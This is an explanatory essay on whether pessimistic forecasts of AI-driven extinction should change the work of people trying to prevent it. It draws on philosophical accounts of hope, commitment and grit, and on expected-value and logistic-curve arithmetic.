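# Prediction and Conviction in Existential-Risk Work: Should Grim Forecasts Change What One Does?

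## The question and the ideas it depends on

Existential-risk work is the effort to prevent human extinction or a loss from which humanity never recovers. The risks include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence, which is the concern in most of the recent writing. Some people who do this work think they will probably fail, and the question is whether that forecast should change what they do. Climate and nuclear campaigners argued over this before AI researchers did, and nobody has settled it.

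Mikhail Samin (2026), in *In partial defence of p(doom)*, put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 80%, and added that he is poorly calibrated on such things. He also runs two small nonprofits, so he has to decide each week what to work on, even though by his own estimate the work will most likely not save anybody.

He works on AI governance and explains the danger to policymakers and the public because of the other 20%. He writes that most of it comes from the possibility that the US government makes sure nobody on the planet builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until people know how to do so safely. A small remainder comes from the possibility that he is wrong about everything. His choice of daily work depends much more on where he thinks the 20% comes from than on the 80%.

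### Five terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count.

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is true, stated as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as a fair coin landing heads has a credence of 50% in rain.

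P(doom) is the informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Samin's 80% is an example. People mean different things by the term. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed further readings: death within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds either human-level AI or superintelligence. Another critic of the term describes people who expect AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand humans alive for study, and who therefore report a p(doom) of about zero.

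A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome, assuming some course of action. For example, the computer scientist David Krueger told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports another conditional forecast from Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment (methods for making an AI's aims match human ones).

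A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why the condition matters. Suppose Anna thinks the risk is 95% if governments do nothing and 20% if they agree to stop, and gives them one chance in five of agreeing. Her overall p(doom) is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% + 4% = 80%.

Suppose Ben's p(doom) is also 80%, but he thinks the risk is the same whether or not governments agree on a treaty. Anna has a strong reason to work on a treaty and Ben has none, but they would think they agreed if they compared only their p(doom) estimates.

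Expected value, the last of the five, is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has an expected value of ten lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applied this to an AI safety institute that another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had founded. He wrote that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is a tenth of a percentage point multiplied by the world's population of a little over eight billion. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 80% to 79.9% or from 5% to 4.9%.

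### Four questions inside one word

People call Samin's outlook pessimism. The word runs together at least four questions:

- What will probably happen?
- What would one's own action change?
- What should one do?
- How should one feel about it?

A commenter in a 2026 online discussion of p(doom) used a football example to show that someone can expect to fail and still have reason to try hard. The captain of a high-school team due to play an exhibition game against top professionals should try hard to win and look for unorthodox strategies, but would be foolish to expect victory even then. The commenter calls himself a pessimist about AI in this sense. He sees many problems that look fatal, works energetically on them anyway, and resents it when people treat a considered forecast as a flaw in his character.

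It is easy to predict that the school team will lose. It is harder to predict how much the captain's own effort changes its chances, and the scoreline is a poor guide to that. This quantity is called the marginal effect, the change in the probability of a good outcome from one more unit of effort. It can be large or tiny whether the outlook is good or bad. Another participant in the same discussion guessed that the difference between his best and worst possible conduct would change p(doom) by less than 0.01 of a percentage point. A forecaster would treat that as a rounding error. But on Gowers's arithmetic, 0.01 of a percentage point is about 800,000 expected lives, and a person deciding how to spend a week might reasonably care about even a small fraction of that.

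What one should do depends on the marginal effect of one's effort and on what else that effort could achieve. The football example makes the captain's side look a little stronger than it is, because the game is already scheduled, the players will spend the afternoon on it either way, and nobody suffers if they try and lose. Someone who gives a career to preventing extinction gives up another career, and perhaps another good cause, such as climate change, which was Gowers's own main worry until recently.

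Motivation and concern do not always follow from how grim a forecast is. One forecaster in the discussion said that the direness of the situation had motivated him at times and rays of hope had at others, but that neither changed what he ought to do. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, which is very low by the standards of the field. He still calls the situation very dire, as Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observed in a reply to him. The essay *Success without dignity* gives a less grim forecast about AI takeover than many, but it warns readers not to relax, arguing that marginal effort is most valuable when things could still go many different ways.

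### Where the estimates stand

Published estimates run from well below 1% to well above 90%. Scribner reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the figure at 99.99%. The physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% in April 2025. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, said in October 2026 that it was 50% if someone builds superintelligence.

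Many of the best-known estimates are lower. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, repeated his range of 10% to 20% in August 2026, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". In 2024 he had explained that the range takes account of other people's opinions, and that his own independent impression was above 50%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% in September 2026. Axios reports that he wrote this in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague whose resignation post accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million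 views, and within a week the public was alarmed by a number that researchers had discussed among themselves for years.

At the low end, the policy analyst Dean Ball gave less than 0.1% in a debate with Tegmark. Yann LeCun, another of the field's pioneers, calls every such figure a wild guess and says AI doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The pseudonymous developer known as 15 said in September 2026 that the chance of AI making humans extinct by 2100 was below 1%, because humanity will always find ways to intervene. Samin also thinks survival depends heavily on people intervening, but he doubts they will and says 80%. We can't tell from Samin's or the developer's estimate how dangerous each thinks AI would be if nobody did anything.

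People who work on the problem full time are no closer to agreement. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field let the organisers of a summit publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Individual estimates also change. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) raises an estimate of 3.38% published a little over a year earlier. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats producing such estimates as little better than making a number up.

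### What people fear a grim estimate will do

Much of the argument over whether to state such numbers aloud is about how they affect people who hear and believe them. Three bad responses come up repeatedly.

Paralysis means ceasing to act because success seems too unlikely to be worth the effort. One participant in the 2026 discussion reached this position calmly. He reasoned that if AI doom has a significant probability, very few people will have any control over it, so almost nobody should care about it, and he found this freeing. A reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* blames the number itself for "fatalistic futility", arguing that people treat it as a constant of nature and forget that it depends on what they do.

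A group with a bunker mentality retreats into itself under perceived threat, distrusts outsiders and makes little attempt to persuade them. The worry is that p(doom) becomes such a group's password. King thought it already worked as one, a way for members of a subculture to recognise each other. Samin, by contrast, asks employees of AI companies for their number to decide how to talk to them. If it is very low, he explains the basic situation, and if it is 80%, he talks about what someone in that job ought to be doing. Still, he suspects that those who answer below 1% either do not know the arguments or are "maybe dumb in some ways", and a group that felt besieged could stop at that suspicion and skip the conversation.

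Grim forecasts can also lead to desperate gambles, because someone convinced that all is lost may conclude that no action, however reckless, can make things worse. In 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but it got no further than the driveway gate. *On AI Doom* reports that the suspect carried papers expressing the belief that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. The essay adds that many leading voices in the field hold views not far from this. Almost none of them conclude that reckless acts can do no further harm, and that reasoning fails on its own terms because it requires doom to be certain. A person who puts doom at 80% still puts survival at 20%, and an act that discredits everyone working for a treaty can reduce that 20%.

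### The two positions

The first position is that forecasts should not govern commitment. It rests on conviction, a settled commitment to a project or value that does not depend on expecting success. An individual can choose only between the world as it would otherwise go and the same world with their work added, and p(doom) gives almost no information about the difference. The estimates are also too unstable to guide decisions. Robins's estimate grew fivefold in about a year. A research institute or a treaty campaign takes much longer than that to build, and people who reconsidered at every revision whether the work was worth doing would never finish.

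The question is also a moral one. Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he would be obliged to do if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. He asked whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he "wasn't making a big effort to reduce that risk." He did not ask whether the effort would succeed. Defenders of conviction think this is the right way to frame the question, because people can fail through no fault of their own but are responsible for whether they try.

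The opposing position is that ignoring the forecast is wishful thinking, because any plan depends on predictions. Samin lobbies policymakers because he predicts that governments could stop superintelligence and that explanation might persuade them to do it. Without those predictions, he would have no more reason to lobby than to study mathematics. A person whose commitment no forecast can change also cannot find out that the plan has stopped working.

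How much it is reasonable to ask of other people also depends on the forecast. A worldwide halt to AI development would be very costly. It looks prudent to someone who shares Tegmark's forecast of 90% and like a ruinous mistake to someone who shares Ball's 0.1%. The host of their debate thought this gap explained most of their disagreement over policy.

Defenders of the forecast can also point out that a forecast brought most people into this work. Gowers's duty to his grandson arises only if he believes something like the 30%, and Tsimerman turned from mathematics to AI safety partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. If a high estimate of the risk is a good enough reason to join, it is hard to see why people should stop acting on that estimate once it implies that they will probably fail.

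The two camps are closer than they sound, since careful people on both sides use conditional forecasts and neither side thinks p(doom) alone is enough to decide what to do. They disagree about what someone should do when every available plan has a poor chance of success. Those who trust the forecast think that person should keep asking what the same effort could achieve elsewhere, and be ready to leave. Those who trust conviction think this readiness is itself harmful, because colleagues and allies cannot rely much on someone who may leave the next time the forecast is revised.

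## Philosophical arguments for commitment without expected success

Conviction is worth defending only if it involves more than ignoring the odds. Several philosophers and one teacher of practical reasoning have tried to explain what else it involves. Most wrote about bakeries, marathons, cancer trials and the climate, and some of their arguments apply to extinction better than others.

### Bets and pledges

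Anna Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. At an early test session, the organisers asked volunteers to write down something they believed. Salamon planned to ask how the world would look if each belief were true and if it were false, but the volunteers wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness", which can't be true or false. At the time she thought they didn't know what beliefs were. In *Believing In* (2024), she concludes that they were doing something sensible that she had no concept for.

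On her account, a prediction resembles a bet on an outcome that the bet does not affect, such as whether it will snow tomorrow. Believing in something is more like a pledge on Kickstarter, a website where a project is funded only if enough people pledge money, so each pledge helps bring the project about. A baker who says "I believe in this bakery" means that she is putting her own time and money into it, and that she expects more of either, from her or from others, to bring good returns. She can mean this and still not be astonished if the bakery closes.

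Salamon lists four differences between committing well and predicting well. Wanting an outcome is a good reason to invest in it but not a reason to expect it. Predictions have probabilities, whereas commitments have strengths, so someone may work hard on a new business through real hardship while knowing that it could easily fail. A forecast is just as accurate if kept private, but a commitment often works only because other people see it. For example, guests who want to turn a dull party into a dance party need to know who else would dance. Finally, a commitment should be simple enough to hold in one's head. Salamon thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked a lot better after it spun off its conferences and workshops and did only alignment research.

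Predictions and convictions also have a good deal in common. People act on both, and both have to be coherent. For example, anyone whose bakery depends on 200 customers a day should have some idea how long each one takes to serve. Evidence can also overturn either one, as when many people stopped believing in Marxism, partly because of Stalin.

Salamon's example is a difficult email that she decides to finish in three hours. Writing it involves dozens of small choices between speed and quality, such as how long to search for a word or whether to accept a clumsy paragraph. Working to a three-hour plan lets her make these choices consistently, instead of spending several minutes on one sentence and then rushing the important ones. Three hours is a poor prediction because it assumes that the printer works, nobody telephones and no new confusion turns up, so she is far more likely to take longer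 than to finish early. But if she worked to the ten hours she might really expect, she would dawdle over every line. So she works to the three-hour plan and can still give a colleague her honest estimate of when the email will arrive.

One reader of *Believing In* replied that the new concept just combines two old ones: an ordinary belief that investing in X will do good, and a public declaration of commitment to X. The same reader thought the three-hour target looked like plain motivated thinking. The first complaint seems largely right. If so, even this kind of conviction includes a forecast of what effort will achieve, and somebody can check that forecast. The second complaint depends on whether people can work towards a target they don't expect to hit. Salamon says she learned to do it through about 20 hours of difficult games in which she kept playing to win while knowing she would probably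 lose. This is one person's report, and she adds that she doesn't know how well the skill works in teams.

Leaders of long-shot projects are tempted to pass off hopes as predictions. Salamon's test for telling the two apart is whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker came to make it. Suppose a chief executive tells investors that sales will triple, and she says so because it gets them to give more. If they knew this, they would keep their money. Another executive says that the business may well fail, describes the one way it could work, and says she is putting in her savings on that premise. Investors could know exactly how she arrived at this and still want to join her. Samin passes the test when he publishes his 80% estimate alongside his reasons for lobbying. A campaign director who privately gives a treaty one chance in twenty but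 tells recruits "we are going to win this" fails it, unless the recruits hear the sentence as encouragement rather than a prediction.

The comparison with Kickstarter is imperfect, because backers there pay only if the project reaches its target, while a campaigner cannot recover the years she gives to a treaty that never gathers enough support. She therefore needs some estimate of how many others will join. Salamon partly concedes this in a footnote, where she describes believing in a project as staking one's reputation on its having enough chance of reaching a critical mass. People who back failed projects lose some of that reputation.

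### What hope adds to wanting

Philosophers have mostly approached the same problem by asking what hope is. Current debate starts from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls the standard account, on which a person hopes for an outcome if she desires it and her credence in it lies strictly between 0 and 1. Almost no version sets a minimum credence above 0, so someone who gives humanity a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival can hope for it as properly as someone who puts the chance at nine in ten.

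This makes hope compatible with almost any forecast, but it also makes hope nearly empty. The philosopher Adrienne Martin illustrates the problem with two cancer patients, whose case Rioux (2022) retells in *Hope as a Source of Grit*. Alan and Bess have joined an early trial of an experimental drug. Both badly want a cure, and both know that it is extremely unlikely. Bess keeps going on the hope that she will be among the 1 percent who are cured, and she plans for life after a cure. Alan puts more of his energy into preparing for death. On the standard account, they have the same desire and the same credence, so it can't explain the difference between them.

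Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, looked for the missing element in hope by comparing hope with precaution. People who have agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder are often advised to plan as if the work will cost $110,000. They need not believe the higher figure, but they adopt it as a working assumption because an overrun would hurt, and they keep to it even when some material turns out to be cheaper than expected. Hope, for Pettit, works the same way in the other direction, through what he calls cognitive resolve. When a low credence might make a person lose heart, she acts as if the outcome she wants were going to happen or had a good chance of happening.

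He gives two reasons why it can be rational. The first is that despair lowers the odds further. Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they stop working properly, and by putting their hope in success they "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign has a 10% chance if its staff work as hard as they can and a 3% chance if they lose heart. The 10% forecast then assumes full effort, so a staff member who gives up on reading it has misread it. The second reason is that a working assumption can stay steady while beliefs change with the news.

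Pettit denies that this involves self-deception, since a hopeful person can say openly what she is doing and why. He allows that she may ask friends not to list every reason for gloom. He also extends the idea to groups, whose members often can't be sure that the others will do their share. They make a ceremony of acting as if everyone will, and the group tends to fall apart when individuals return to their less cheerful private beliefs.

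Martin rejects Pettit's claim that hopeful people act as if the chances were better than they are. She thinks they usually take the chances as they are and judge them good enough to try. Her account adds two things to desire and credence: the hopeful person regards the odds as permitting her to plan, imagine and look forward, and she counts her desire for the outcome as a reason to do so.

Martin's version is safer for anyone whose projects could fail badly. If Bess acted as though a cure were likely, she might not write a will. A campaigner who acted as though a treaty were likely might make no plans for governments refusing to sign, even though she thinks they probably will refuse. The builder's client in Pettit's example loses little by planning for a cost that never comes, but planning on success can use up everything a person has if the project fails.

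Rioux objects that Martin can't explain why hope reliably sustains people. In Martin's theory, hope strengthens motivation mainly through daydreams, which reveal new attractions in the goal, but Martin admits that they can reveal drawbacks instead. In Rioux's example, two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, have each spent two years on a manuscript and been rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and rate their chances the same. Jules gives up, while Gabriel revises the book and sends it out again. Rioux thinks both may be rational.

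She explains this through the decision theory of Lara Buchak, which lets people differ in how much weight they give to a good but unlikely outcome. For a gamble with one good and one bad result, standard theory sets

value = bad + p × (good − bad),

where p is the probability of the good result. Buchak replaces p with r(p), a weight that depends on the person's attitude to risk. Say that failure is worth 0 to both novelists, a published novel 100, and another career a certain 20, and that each has a 10% chance. Jules weights probabilities at face value, gets 10 for carrying on, and sensibly takes the other job. Gabriel focuses on how good success would be. If his weight is the square root of p, he gets about 32 and sensibly carries on.

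Gabriel has judged the odds correctly, and he would stop if they became bad enough. With these numbers, Jules should stop once his chance of success falls below 20%, and Gabriel, because of his hope, once his falls below 4%. Defenders of standard expected utility would say that Gabriel's weighting is a mistake even if he holds it sincerely, and these calculations can't settle that dispute. Such a weighting is also easier to excuse in a novelist, who risks his own years, than in the head of a charity, who risks donors' money.

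### Deciding to do what one will probably not do

Hope concerns outcomes, many of which no one controls. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić considers a person's own future conduct and makes the bolder claim that a person can rationally resolve to do something, and believe they will do it, even when the evidence suggests they will probably fail.

Marušić's argument starts from promises. Someone about to promise lifelong fidelity knows that many people break that promise. If she believes there is a good chance she will break hers, she seems insincere in making it, and if she believes she will keep it, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. Promising only to try doesn't solve the problem. Marušić told Marshall, in *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, that it makes sense to promise to try when something might prevent one from succeeding, such as a late train that could make one miss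 a two o'clock meeting. But nothing outside her can prevent her from being faithful. She will fail only if she stops trying, so by promising only to try, she suggests that she may stop.

Marušić's solution is to distinguish two ways of settling what one will do. A person can predict it from the evidence, or decide it based on reasons for doing it. He holds that she should decide when the matter is up to her. If she instead predicted whether she would keep her commitment, she would come close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, a denial of her own freedom.

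A marathon shows how this is meant to work. A runner has an 80% chance of winning a place through the draw and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of actually running the race. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on each and put the chance of both at 64%. The runner can't treat them alike, because she can decide to run if she wins a place, but it makes no sense to decide to run if she runs. Marušić still thinks she should take into account the 20% chance that she gets a place and then doesn't run, and says that people who decided without any information about likelihoods would be stupid. On this view, she should treat that 20% as a measure of difficulty, ask whether the race is worth so much effort, and train accordingly.

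Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, add a distinction about when such a decision lapses. On the morning of the race, the runner may have an injured ankle, or she may want to stay in bed. Both make it less likely that she will run, but only the injury gives her a reason not to. Her decision can therefore depend on the state of her ankle but not on whether she still feels like running. They also argue that ordinary decision theory leaves an agent saying, incoherently, that she will run the marathon although there is a 20% chance that she won't.

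Evidentialists, who hold that people should believe what their evidence supports, see nothing incoherent in a person's intending to run while giving herself an 80% chance of doing so. Their best reply distinguishes two senses of "difficult". Moving a heavy chest of drawers takes effort, but the person pushing it may be quite sure of success, whereas most attempts to give up gambling fail. A gambler who thinks only about effort may decide to rely on willpower and keep his friends at the casino. He sees that he ought to pay the casino to bar him when he predicts that he will otherwise fail. Marušić accepts that people sometimes have to look at themselves as an observer would, but one reviewer of his book objected that the theory then relies on the forecast where it matters most. Once the casino has barred the gambler, his odds are better and his confidence no longer goes against the evidence.

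The evidentialists are probably right about belief. They have less to object to about action, because they too can tell the gambler to resolve to quit, and that resolution is most of what defenders of conviction need. A person can commit fully while keeping an honest estimate of whether she will follow through, and the estimate helps her choose precautions.

The larger limit on Marušić's argument, which he sets himself, is that it covers only what is up to the agent. For somebody lobbying to prevent extinction, almost everything that decides the outcome is outside her control, like the draw for places. She has to judge from the evidence, like anyone else, whether governments will sign a treaty, but she can resolve to stay in her job. Even if most people who take such jobs leave within three years, on Marušić's view she may still promise her colleagues that she will stay for five, and they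 may have good reason to accept her promise. This partly answers the worry that nobody can rely on people who follow forecasts, because the promise concerns her conduct and leaves her free to report the odds of the treaty accurately.

### Acting for reasons other than the result

A campaigner might think a treaty has almost no chance and still believe it is right to fight for it. In *Hopeful pessimism* (2025), Mara van der Lugt, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, defends this position for climate activists. She wants them to strive for change without expecting anything from their efforts except the knowledge that they have done their moral duty. She argues against fatalists, who think the future is fixed, rather than pessimists, who only expect it to be bad.

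Van der Lugt takes her central distinction from two versions of a painting called *Hope* that G. F. Watts made in the 1880s, one greenish and one blue. Green hope is the expectation of something good, while blue hope is "sustained action in the face of likely failure, motivated by love and determination." Mares (2025) explains in *Imagine Sisyphus happy* that she is building on Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. Havel distinguished hope for particular results from a state of mind based on the certainty that something makes sense however it turns out. Van der Lugt's strongest example is the Warsaw ghetto uprising of 1943. The Jewish fighters had almost no chance of winning, and she holds that justice, dignity and solidarity justified the uprising anyway.

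She also argues, on practical grounds, that optimistic campaigns need successes to keep them going. New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* quotes a description of such campaigns as "quick to burn up, quick to burn out". People who never expected to win have less to be disappointed about. This is plausible, but it is a psychological claim that philosophical argument can't establish, so experiments on hope are a better guide.

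Van der Lugt's case rests partly on results. Every tonne of carbon dioxide and every fraction of a degree matters, so a climate movement that misses its targets still prevents some suffering. She dislikes the popular comparison of climate change to a comet that wipes out life on earth, because climate change is neither immediate nor total, and she would replace the slogan "now or never" with "now and forever". Mares reports that she treats this as the secondary argument. It also carries over least well to extinction, which is like the comet. A treaty that almost prevents extinction saves nobody. Efforts against extinction can partly succeed only by lowering its probability, as when Gowers counted a tenth of a percentage point as eight million lives. That argument depends on the forecast again, so only the appeal to dignity and duty is left as a reason for commitment without expected success.

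First Things' *Hope Without God?* criticizes this remaining hope. The review argues that if activists believe it is too late to halt or meaningfully reduce warming, their hope is irrational and their activism futile. If they don't really believe it, their hope has some chance of coming true and is no longer pessimistic. The review thinks blue hope makes sense only with a religious horizon, because without God, losing the future means losing everything. It notes that Sam, the hobbit in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* whom van der Lugt takes as a model, lives in a world with a deeper law behind it.

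The dilemma between "too late" and "likely to succeed" leaves out the most common case, in which success is possible but unlikely. A person who gives a campaign a one-in-ten chance is a pessimist whose hope might come true. The review's argument is stronger when failure is certain. Andy Mueller, a philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that nobody can rationally hope for something while knowing that it will not happen, and van der Lugt's own appeal to uncertainty suggests that she would not dispute this. But people can have reasons to act other than hope for an outcome. For example, few people would call a nurse irrational for sitting with a dying patient whom she does not hope to cure.

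Even so, the Warsaw example is less relevant to careers than it seems. The ghetto's fighters faced murder whether or not they fought, so they gave up very little by fighting. Someone choosing a career has alternatives, and although a hopeless fight can be noble, it may not be the best use of forty years.

Rochelle, in *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique*, raises a different objection to van der Lugt's view that pessimism is a virtue. If pessimism means leaning towards gloomy estimates whatever the evidence, it undermines the clear-sightedness van der Lugt values, and if it means estimating bad odds correctly, it is ordinary reasoning and no special virtue. Rochelle suggests treating it as a set of separate virtues, such as moral courage and intellectual honesty, which seems to answer the objection. A second criticism is harder to answer. Van der Lugt applies the features of one person's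 hope to movements and nations without explaining how a group can have such a state of mind. A movement needs many people to keep taking part, and one member's private certainty that the work makes sense doesn't get the others to do so.

Some environmental writers hold that climate collapse is already unavoidable. Thaler (2023) partly defends them in *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*. His main example is Roy Scranton, who argues that carbon-fuelled civilisation is already dead and that people should learn to accept its end. Scranton has written that "we don't need more politics. We need more hospice." Andreas Malm, who advocates sabotage of fossil-fuel infrastructure, replies that such writers treat collapse as inevitable when it is only probable, and that their despair helps to bring it about.

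Thaler agrees with Malm about the practical advice but not about the despair. He reads Scranton as attacking optimism, especially the comfortable belief that inventions or ordinary elections will solve the problem, which makes it easier to leave everything as it is. Beneath this attack he finds what the philosopher Jonathan Lear called radical hope. Lear developed the idea from the case of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow Nation, whose people lost the way of life that had given them their idea of a good life. Plenty Coups trusted that something good would emerge, even though nobody yet had the concepts to describe it. On this reading, declaring a civilisation dead makes room for another. Thaler admits that he is reading these authors against much of what they explicitly say. He also rejects their contempt for all activism, because every fraction of a degree of warming matters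 and organised resistance can still affect how much occurs. He argues that they mistakenly treat the end of one civilisation as if it were the end of the species.

That last distinction also limits his defence, because radical hope depends on there being survivors. The Crow were still there to build a life they couldn't yet imagine, and some people would still be there after the fall of carbon-fuelled capitalism. Nobody would be there after extinction, and if humanity permanently lost its prospects, by definition nothing comparable would emerge afterwards. So radical hope offers no comfort about an existential catastrophe itself, but it can help people whose plan for avoiding one has failed. For example, a researcher who stops believing in her own approach to AI safety might stay in the field because she thinks somebody will find an approach that nobody has yet described.

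### Which project, and for how long

Together, these arguments refute the claim that poor odds alone make commitment irrational. A person can work towards a target she doesn't expect to hit, stay resolute at a 10% chance of success, promise to persist where others have quit, or act from duty. None of these requires her to believe anything false. This matters because people who announce grim forecasts constantly hear that they should either give up or be more hopeful.

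The arguments do much less to help anyone choose between causes. If a worthy goal makes effort worthwhile whatever happens, then campaigns against nuclear weapons, for pandemic preparedness and for a halt to AI all qualify, as do hundreds of causes unrelated to extinction. Pettit's resolve would help a person persist in any of them. Salamon's account discriminates more between causes because it depends on what further investment would return, but estimating that return requires a forecast. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, whose work is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that hoping always rules out other attitudes that might have served better. Some people who expect to lose have proposed choosing projects by how much each would raise the log-odds of success, but that also requires an estimate of what each project would change.

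Morton and Paul's *Grit* (2019) is the most direct discussion of when to give up. They observe that people often abandon hard goals because setbacks convince them that they will fail, not because their willpower runs out. A novelist's rejections are painful, but they are also evidence, since most writers who are rejected many times never find an audience. Morton and Paul argue that someone committed to a goal may reasonably demand stronger evidence than an uncommitted observer would before concluding that it is hopeless. But she may not ignore the evidence, and they say that some perseverance is delusional and ought to stop. People who live in poverty or face severe discrimination may do better by responding quickly to bad news. By the same reasoning, a tenured mathematician can reasonably try AI safety work for longer than a graduate living from one short grant to the next.

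This produces a gap between the odds needed to start and the odds at which to stop. Someone might refuse to join a campaign with less than a 5% chance of success but, having joined, stay until the chance falls below 2%. The gap makes sense because early setbacks are noisy evidence and stopping throws away skills and relationships that took years to build. But it has the awkward consequence that, at 3%, one person is right to stay and another, with the same evidence and values, is right not to join. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a reply to Morton and Paul, raises this difficulty of reconciling a person's reasoning before she commits with her reasoning afterwards. The skills and relationships explain part of the difference. If only the act of commitment explained the rest, a person could make a bad project reasonable by joining it.

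Marušić and Schwenkler's distinction between a runner who breaks an ankle and one who merely wants to stay in bed suggests a better way to decide when to quit. A campaigner for an AI treaty who reads that a respected researcher has raised his p(doom) from 60% to 70% will feel worse, but she has usually learned nothing about whether her campaign can work. Her wish to quit is like the runner's wish to stay in bed. If the one government whose signature the treaty needs passes a law against signing, that is like the broken ankle. She can decide beforehand which events would be reason to quit and tell her colleagues, who can then rely on her until one of them happens. But to identify those events, she has to know how her work was supposed to change the outcome and by roughly how much.

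## Expected value when success is unlikely

Expected-value reasoning begins with the amount by which someone's work changes the outcome. Suppose humanity has a probability p of surviving without a certain campaigner's help, and survival is worth V more than extinction. If her work raises the probability by Δp, the expected value of the future goes from p × V to (p + Δp) × V. Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of her work:

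value = Δp × V.

The expected value of acting is the marginal effect on the risk times the stakes, because the original forecast cancels out. Gowers's tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth the same at any level of risk, and a high risk does not by itself make action pointless.

A low probability of success, p, could still make action less effective. If raising p by a percentage point is much harder at 2% than at 50%, a grim forecast is a reason to expect each year of effort to produce a smaller increase in p (Δp), and so less value. Whether it is harder depends on how projects bring about success.

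### The S-shaped curve

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a fictional investor, Amber, asks a computer-security expert, Coral, to advise a company whose drones will trade goods in poor countries. The head of the company dismisses the worry that somebody might trick the drones into giving money away. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds at a million to one against and thinks tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one against, which would raise the chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement would take a project with a 15% chance to 47%.

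The mathematics behind Coral's answer is short. Let x be the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the logistic curve. It is nearly flat when p is close to 0, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again when p is close to 1. Differentiating gives its slope:

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p),

because 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) equals p and e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)) equals 1 − p. The slope is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. A small improvement in the odds therefore adds about 25 times as much probability at 50% as at 1%.

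For larger improvements, it is easier to work with the odds. A project that doubles the odds of success changes them from p / (1 − p) to 2p / (1 − p), which raises the probability of success from p to 2p / (1 + p).

| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
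| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |

Samin, whose p(doom) is 80%, is in the second row. Doubling the odds of survival gains him four-fifths of what it gains someone who puts survival at 50%, so his forecast gives him little reason to slow down. The gain also shrinks when survival is already very likely. With Dean Ball's p(doom) of 0.1%, doubling the odds raises the chance of survival from 99.9% to 99.95%, which is less than one two-hundredth of Samin's gain. Confident optimism reduces the value of effort just as confident despair does, though people seldom accuse optimists of making effort look pointless.

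The last row matches Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99%. A hundredth of a percentage point is still worth 800,000 lives on Gowers's arithmetic, but no single person doubles humanity's odds. If a whole career multiplied those odds by 1.0001, it would be worth about 200,000 expected lives at a 50% chance of survival, about 8,000 at 1%, and about 80 at 0.01%. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that preventing a child's death from malaria costs about $3,710 on average. Someone who gave $10,000 a year to that cause for thirty years would also save about 80 people, with far less doubt. So on these invented numbers, a forecast as grim as Yampolskiy's could be a good reason to do something else, but one as grim as Samin's could not.

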